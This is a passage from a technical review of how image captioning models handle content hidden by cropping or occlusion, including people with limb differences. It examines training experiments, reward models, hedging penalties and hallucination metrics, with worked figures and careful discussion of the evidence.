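A photograph that stops at the suited man's waist may look the same whether he has one leg or two. The table's illustrative prior of 0.998 assumes that one man in 500 does not have two legs. If a project accepted "he has two legs" for 10,000 such photographs, about 20 of the captions would be false. Its accuracy would be 99.8%, but every error would concern a man with a limb difference. Errors about black shoes would be more frequent but would involve all sorts of men. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

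Rejecting the claim "he has two legs" when the photograph doesn't show whether he does deprives the reader of almost no information, since anyone who doesn't know otherwise will assume it. This is a strong argument for asking what the picture contributes as well as how probable a claim is. The rejection should mean only that the photograph doesn't support the claim, because there is no more visible evidence that the man has one leg than that he has two.

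Few captions state that someone has two legs, but many imply something similar. If a portrait cuts off a woman's left arm above the elbow, the caption "her hands are folded in her lap" describes her pose and also implies that she has two hands. An annotator who checks only the pose could miss that implication.

Sometimes the visible part of a photograph changes how likely a claim about the hidden part is. Suppose the suited man is leaning on crutches, and crutches are 50 times as common in photographs of men without two legs as in photographs of men with two. The probability that he has two legs would fall from 0.998 to about 0.91. He probably still has two, one of them perhaps injured, but the claim is no longer nearly certain. These figures are also illustrative.

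When the whole body is in the frame, the difficulty is telling a missing limb from a hidden one. Cho, Choi and Choi (2025), in *AJAHR*, studied programs that reconstruct a three-dimensional body from a single photograph. Earlier programs often gave people with amputations intact limbs because the training data came from people without amputations. Cho and colleagues cite a review of 704 public datasets of human movement that found none showing people with disabilities doing sports or everyday tasks. They added a component that classifies each limb as intact or amputated, and trained their system partly on more than a million synthetic images.

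*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity in its labels. Annotators classify each limb joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. If the end of a residual limb is clearly visible and the person is not wearing a prosthesis, annotators label the joints beyond it as absent. They give these joints the flag that normally marks a joint as visible, but record no position. They thus treat the absence as visible in the photograph, whereas a joint hidden behind a table may still be there.

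The same distinction applies to captions. "His left arm ends below the elbow" is grounded if the end of the arm is visible. If a jacket sleeve covers it or the edge of the picture cuts it off, the photograph may support neither that claim nor the claim that he has a left hand.

Image generators can fill in missing parts of a photograph with invented content. Many of the photographs that Qi and colleagues collected were close-ups with cropped limbs, so they used a generator to extend them into half-length or full-length pictures for training. The labels can be correct for the extended pictures, but those pictures do not show what the real person looked like outside the original frame.

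Generators can also change what is in view. Qi and colleagues compared six of them, each on 100 test images. The best kept the person's prosthesis or residual limb in all 100, and the worst in only 20. *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025), a BBC News report, describes how the former Paralympic swimmer Jess Smith uploaded a full-length photograph of herself to ChatGPT and specified that she was missing her left arm from below the elbow. The results mostly showed a woman with two arms or with a metal device representing a prosthesis. Rufo reports that ChatGPT could produce the image when Smith tried again in October 2025.

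These studies concern body reconstruction and image generation, so they do not measure how often captioners make the same mistake. But together with the errors on animals with missing legs, they are a reason to test captioners on full-length and cropped photographs of people with limb differences. The full-length photographs would show whether a model overlooks a visible limb difference, and the cropped ones would show whether it mentions limbs that the picture does not show.

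Even an accurate description of a visible limb difference can include an unsupported claim about its cause. *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves "amputation" for the removal of a limb by surgery or injury, not a difference present from birth. A photograph may clearly show that a man's right leg ends above the knee without showing whether part of it was removed or he was born that way. "His right leg ends above the knee" would then be grounded, but "he is an amputee" would need further evidence.

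## Training experiments on unseen content

Developers can change how much a captioner infers by changing its training captions or rewards. Most of their experiments aim to reduce hallucinations in general and don't separate hidden or cropped content from other errors. These experiments still give some evidence of what happens when training encourages a model to guess, leave things out, hedge or point out that something is not visible.

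### Captions with and without guesses

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a captioner with an adjustable level of inference. They ran a recognition model called RAM on COCO photographs in which people had labelled the objects, and counted each labelled object as detected if RAM found it and undetected if it didn't. They then prepared one set of about 10,000 captions, written by GPT-4, that mentioned only detected objects, and another of 23,000 existing detailed captions that also mentioned undetected ones.

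People had found the undetected objects in the photographs, so they were real, but many labelled objects in COCO are hard to see. Zhai and colleagues describe one person with only the knees visible, and another whose presence at a table is clear mainly from a pair of hands. A viewer can be sure that a pair of hands belongs to a person even if a recognition model finds nobody. The sorting therefore depends on what RAM can recognise, which can differ from what the picture supports.

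To control the captions, Zhai and colleagues added one step just before the model chooses each word. At that point the model has a list of numbers, *e*, from which it works out the next word. The added step changes it to

*e*′ = *e* + *εWe*

Here *W* is a grid of numbers learned in training and *ε* is the control value. The researchers set *ε* to −1 for captions that mention only detected objects and to +1 for the others, and left the rest of the model unchanged. After training, a user can choose any value from −1 (least inference) to +1 (most).

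The researchers tested two sizes of the model LLaVA on 100 other photographs. GPT-4 compared the objects mentioned in each caption with a list of the objects in the photograph. In the table, "absent" is the percentage of mentioned objects that were not on the list, and "coverage" is the percentage of listed objects that the caption mentioned.

| Control value | Smaller model, absent | Smaller model, coverage | Larger model, absent | Larger model, coverage |
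|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.3 | 33.6 | 16.0 | 33.4 |
| +1 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| +0.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 14.4 | 32.3 |
| −0.5 | 24.9 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 33.1 |
| −1 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 6.4 | 34.4 |

At −1, both models mentioned fewer absent objects without losing coverage. Their captions were longer than the original ones, at about 135 words instead of 109, so the improvement did not come from saying less. But the control was less gradual than expected from the formula. For the larger model, the three higher values gave nearly the same result, and most of the change came between −0.5 and −1.

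A single control value also can't separate good inferences from poor ones. Zhai and colleagues argue that some hallucinations are useful. In one of their examples, a cat is behind a door with its paw reaching underneath, and a robot that inferred the cat could avoid pushing the door. In another, inferring chairs that a photograph of a dining table does not show helps a robot. Lowering the control value could remove both inferences, although the evidence for them differs. The paw is strong evidence of a cat, so most definitions would not count the cat as a hallucination, while the chairs are inferred mainly from what people usually put around tables.

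### Putting guesses in brackets

Zhai and colleagues also tried marking inferred objects by putting square brackets around every undetected object in the 23,000 captions, and trained LLaVA on the result. The model learned to bracket some of the objects in its own captions. In the smaller model's captions, 64% of the bracketed objects were absent from the image, compared with 17% of the rest.

The best-known result of the study, a 44% reduction in hallucination, comes from this experiment and depends on how the researchers counted. They did not count a bracketed object as an error even if it was absent, but they kept it in the total number of objects. On that basis, the error rate fell from 25.3% to 14.0%. The model's captions had on average 7.63 objects without brackets and 1.66 with them, so the number of absent objects per caption was

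7.63 × 0.171 + 1.66 × 0.639 ≈ 2.4

The original model also mentioned about 2.4 absent objects per caption. Training did not reduce this number, but the trained model put nearly half of the absent objects in brackets. For the larger model, the same calculation gives about 1.7 absent objects per caption, up from 1.4. Its results in the table may also benefit from this way of counting, because its training captions had brackets too.

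A bracketed guess is better for a reader than an unmarked one. If the caption of the man cropped at the waist mentioned "[shoes]", the reader would know not to rely on that detail. But annotators following the SHEEP guidelines judge a hedged claim as if it had no hedge, and would presumably treat brackets the same way. By that standard, the bracketing model was no better than the original.

Later researchers have made inference adjustable without the brackets. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) uses two scoring models to guide a captioner as it writes, one that rewards avoiding absent objects and one that rewards mentioning present ones. An object detector supplies the second score, so mentioning a hidden hand or an out-of-frame shoe would probably not raise it, however well the picture supported the claim.

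### Fewer errors and less detail

Reward models give developers a more direct way to discourage guesses. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* trained a reward model on the M-HalDetect labels and used it for rejection sampling, in which the captioner InstructBLIP wrote several captions and the researchers kept the one the model scored highest. The researchers also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labelled segments. Both methods significantly reduced hallucinations, but neither rewarded captions for being informative. The researchers left that to future work.

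According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), M-HalDetect's labels cover captions of about 4,000 COCO photographs, and a later method by Xiao and colleagues adds labels for how severe each hallucination is. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) tests a new reward model on the M-HalDetect labels, so the choices annotators made in 2023 between "analysis" and "unsure" still affect which reward models look accurate. *ZINA* used its own labels for a system that finds and corrects errors, rather than to train a captioner. In one caption, *ZINA* changed "eight" ticket machines to "at least eight" where the row ran back into a blurred background, which keeps what the picture supports without guessing the full number.

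A model can easily earn a reward for avoiding errors by writing very little. When Zhai and colleagues scored InstructBLIP with CHAIR, only 1.7% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image, but its captions averaged 2.3 words. In their own test, its captions averaged 108 words and 22.3% of the objects were absent. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites research showing that models rely less on the image and more on their own text as a caption gets longer. It also cites Jung and colleagues' finding that methods for reducing hallucination improve precision on CHAIR but lower recall, so captions contain fewer false objects but also fewer true ones.

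The loss of detail can affect things in plain view. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, rewarding captions with a single overall score made them shorter and worse at stating how many objects were in a picture. On a separate captioning benchmark, *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that the score for numbers fell from 44.1 to 31.1 out of 100 when the judge had no reference caption, but rose to 49.8 with the study's own reward for individual claims. To discourage captions that say too little, that reward is neutral instead of maximum when the judge finds no difference between a caption and the reference.

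Rewarding a captioner for information without checking whether it is correct can make it hallucinate more. CapRL rewards a captioner when another model can answer questions about the picture from the caption alone. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that a captioner trained this way scored 1.3% worse on hallucination than the model it started from, while one trained with an added reward for correctness scored 0.5% better than its own starting model. The changes are small and the two captioners started from different models, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

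### Learning to reject what is there

A model trained to reject absent objects may also start rejecting objects that are present. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *When Prompts Override Vision*. They trained two models on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. Many pairs were answers to questions that made a false assumption. For example, when a question asked about the high heels of someone who wasn't wearing any, the better response pointed this out and the worse one described the heels.

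The test included objects that would suit the scene but were absent, such as a baseball cap in a picture of a baseball game. The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after the version of training that gave more weight to pairs with a clear contrast. The last row comes from a different benchmark, CP-Bench.

| | LLaVA-1.5, before | LLaVA-1.5, after | Qwen2-VL, before | Qwen2-VL, after |
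|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a present object | 94.9 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Rejecting a plausible absent object | 58.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Rejecting a question's false assumption | 5.9 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| Accepting a question's true assumption | 100.0 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 69.6 |

Both models became much better at rejecting false assumptions, but they also wrongly rejected more true ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people ask about things that are not there. On CP-Bench, the share of false assumptions that LLaVA-1.5 rejected rose from 0.5% to 73.5%. Because it did worse on true assumptions, it would answer more questions correctly overall than before only if more than about 27% of them had a false assumption. Most questions about photographs probably concern something in view.

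Training of this kind could also teach a model to reject questions in the wrong way. If someone asks what colour the cropped man's shoes are, the model should answer that they are outside the picture. "He is not wearing shoes" also rejects the question's assumption, but it is a new guess and almost certainly false. Khayatan and colleagues did not test cropped objects separately, so their scores do not show which answer the trained models would give.

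They did find a problem with the length of descriptions. In their simplest method, only one response in each pair came from a prompt with a hint about which objects were present or absent. The two responses could then differ in length as well as accuracy, and the model could learn to write very short or very long descriptions. They therefore also made pairs in which both prompts had hints, and pairs in which they replaced one sentence of a description with a false one and let the model continue from there. Correcting only the hallucinated words, as RLHF-V's annotators did, should also keep lengths similar, except where annotators have to delete a claim about unseen content.

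### What happens to hedges

A captioner can also avoid penalties by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* discourages this by counting phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell". Each caption may contain one per 90 words without penalty, and beyond that

new reward = old reward × e^(−0.1 × number of extra hedges)

A 200-word caption can have two hedges for free. With four, it keeps 82% of its reward.

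The model trained without the penalty used 1.75 hedges per 100 words, and the model trained with it used 0.89. This is good evidence that a reward can change how often a captioner hedges. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it doesn't show whether training without the penalty increased hedging. The penalty had little effect on accuracy. With it, hallucinations per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

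The study's judge is told to accept uncertainty if the picture is unclear, but the penalty only counts hedging phrases, whether or not the hedge is justified. It would treat "he may be standing" when the man's legs are out of view the same as "the cup may be white" when the cup is plainly white. Once a caption has used up the hedges allowed without penalty, the captioner scores better by leaving out the man's posture or stating it as a fact.

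Hedging can lose reward even if nobody means to penalise it. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) collected 25,497 object mentions from five models' captions and separated claims that an object was present from mentions that made no such claim, including hedges ("possibly a remote control") and denials ("no cars are visible"). CHAIR counted 49% to 59% of the hedged mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. THRONE, a metric that uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies that an object exists, counted 55% to 62%.

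Roughly half of the hedged objects were absent, as measured by CHAIR, which ignores hedges. When the same models stated without a hedge that an object was present, they were wrong 6% to 28% of the time on random images. The hedges were therefore mostly warranted, and a captioner that dropped them but kept the guesses would mislead readers more.

Honest statements about what the picture leaves out can fare even worse. SVAR, one of the hallucination detectors that Hsu and colleagues tested, flagged 97% to 100% of denials, because it looks for signs that a word is based on the image and a denied object leaves none. It would probably also flag a sentence like "his shoes are not visible." Adding examples of hedges and denials to the training data largely solved the problem for detectors used with LLaVA-1.5. Detectors used with four newer models needed five to ten times as many examples and then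 missed more real hallucinations. Hedges remained the hardest case.

Hsu and colleagues point out that a developer could improve a captioner's score on these metrics just by making it hedge or deny less. They did not train a captioner to test this.

### Strict and lenient labels for the two pictures

A simple reward shows how labels could affect what a captioner writes about the woman and the suited man. Suppose it gains one point for a claim that annotators accept, loses *c* points for one they mark as a hallucination, and gets nothing for leaving the claim out. If they accept the claim with probability *p*, including it pays on average when

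*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the penalty for a marked claim is one point, the captioner should include claims with more than a 50% chance of acceptance. A four-point penalty raises that threshold to 80%.

Strict annotators would flag every claim about anything not visible in the picture. They would accept "she is holding a cup" only if they could see her fingers, so a captioner trained on their labels would learn to look for fingers and ignore the forearm behind the raised cup. It might write "a woman with a cup in front of her". For the man, it would leave out his posture and shoes, or perhaps describe him as "shown from the waist up", which is accurate and useful.

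Lenient annotators would accept any plausible claim. The captioner would be right about the woman in this picture, but it could get the same point for "holding" when a cup stood on a table in front of someone's arm. It would also get a point for saying "He wears black shoes" about every cropped man in a suit, though that claim would be false 54% of the time under the illustrative figures used earlier for Bayes' rule.

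"He is standing" is different because annotators are likely to disagree about it. If half of them accept it, *p* is 50%, and the size of the penalty, rather than anything in the picture, determines whether the captioner includes the claim.

Researchers have tested some of these predictions for captions in general. *ClaimDiff-RL* supports the prediction that penalties lead to omissions. Khayatan and colleagues show that training a model against false claims can make it reject true ones, although the objects in question were in the picture.

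There is weaker evidence that lenient training leads to more guesses. When Zhai and colleagues increased LLaVA's training data from 80,000 to 158,000 examples, the share of absent objects in its captions rose from 19.7% to 25.3%. They suspect that the training captions mentioned real objects that the model could not make out, so it learned to add objects that usually go with the rest of the scene. The captions also grew from 92 to 110 words, which could explain part of the increase. But giving another version of LLaVA sharper images reduced the share from 21.7% to 16.0% with almost no change in caption length, which supports their explanation.

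None of these studies trained one captioner on strict labels and another on lenient labels for the same hidden or cropped content. The predictions about the woman's grip and the man's shoes are therefore untested. Testing them would require two sets of labels for the same captions, and full-length photographs to check what the captioners wrote about the cropped versions.

### Guessing or asking for another photograph

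When content is missing, a model can also output a request to see more. Liu and colleagues had annotators choose which way to move the camera for photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, and trained models to make the same choice. They call this task Directional Guidance.

They made the training examples by cropping photographs that had been good enough:

1. They took a photograph with a question about it and a record of where the answer was visible, and kept it only if the model answered correctly.
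2. They cut away part of the relevant object from the left, right, top or bottom, and asked the model the question again.
3. If the model now failed, the correct response was to move the camera towards the missing part. If it still succeeded, the correct response was to leave the photograph unchanged.

They also paired questions with unrelated photographs to teach the model that moving the camera sometimes doesn't help. They then turned each example into a multiple-choice question with six options: the four directions, no change, and none of these.

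The test had 821 questions about real photographs, and for 291 of them annotators had agreed on a direction that could help. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for models trained with the full range of crops and a fixed order of options. Random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

| | All questions, before | Direction needed, before | All questions, after | Direction needed, after |
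|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, larger | 53 | 1 | 63 | 43 |
| LLaVA-1.5, smaller | 42 | 10 | 58 | 44 |
| InstructBLIP | 31 | 4 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 19 | not trained | not trained |

Before training, the open models almost never gave a correct direction. Afterwards, the larger LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4o by three points overall and by 24 points where a direction was needed. The trained models also made fewer of the worst errors, such as choosing "up" when the answer was "down". These are all old models, so the results are better evidence of how well the training method works than of what current models can do.

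The improvement came with lower accuracy on questions where no direction was needed. Based on the figures in the table, the larger LLaVA-1.5 was right on about 74% of these, compared with about 82% before training and 83% for GPT-4o. Another version was right on 52% of the questions that needed a direction but only about 55% of the others. One likely reason is that the researchers made all six options equally common in training, so two thirds of the training examples called for moving the camera, compared with 35% of the test questions.

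The method allows some inference about hidden content. For example, if a crop removes a woman's hand and the model still answers "a cup" when asked what she is holding, the method treats the photograph as sufficient. A strict annotator would disagree, but the forearm and the raised cup are good evidence that she is holding it.

The method can also count a lucky guess as a sign that the photograph contains enough evidence. If the question is about the colour of a man's shoes and the crop removes them, a model that answers "black" because of his suit will sometimes be right, and the method then teaches it to leave the photograph unchanged. Asking the same question with a blank image, or with an image that shows a suit but no shoes, would help identify such cases.

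OpenView's training on panoramas also hides content from the model, but it rewards the most plausible guess about what is missing. For a photograph cut off at the man's waist, such training could reward "black shoes", while Directional Guidance would reward "down" if the model had failed to name the shoes' colour. A caption's reader has usually not asked for a guess, which is useful for extending the picture, or for a direction, which is useful to someone who can take another one.

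A model could learn both skills if its instructions made clear which one the user wanted. But neither study tested whether its training changed ordinary captions, where the model has to choose between guessing at unseen content, saying that it is out of view, and not mentioning it.
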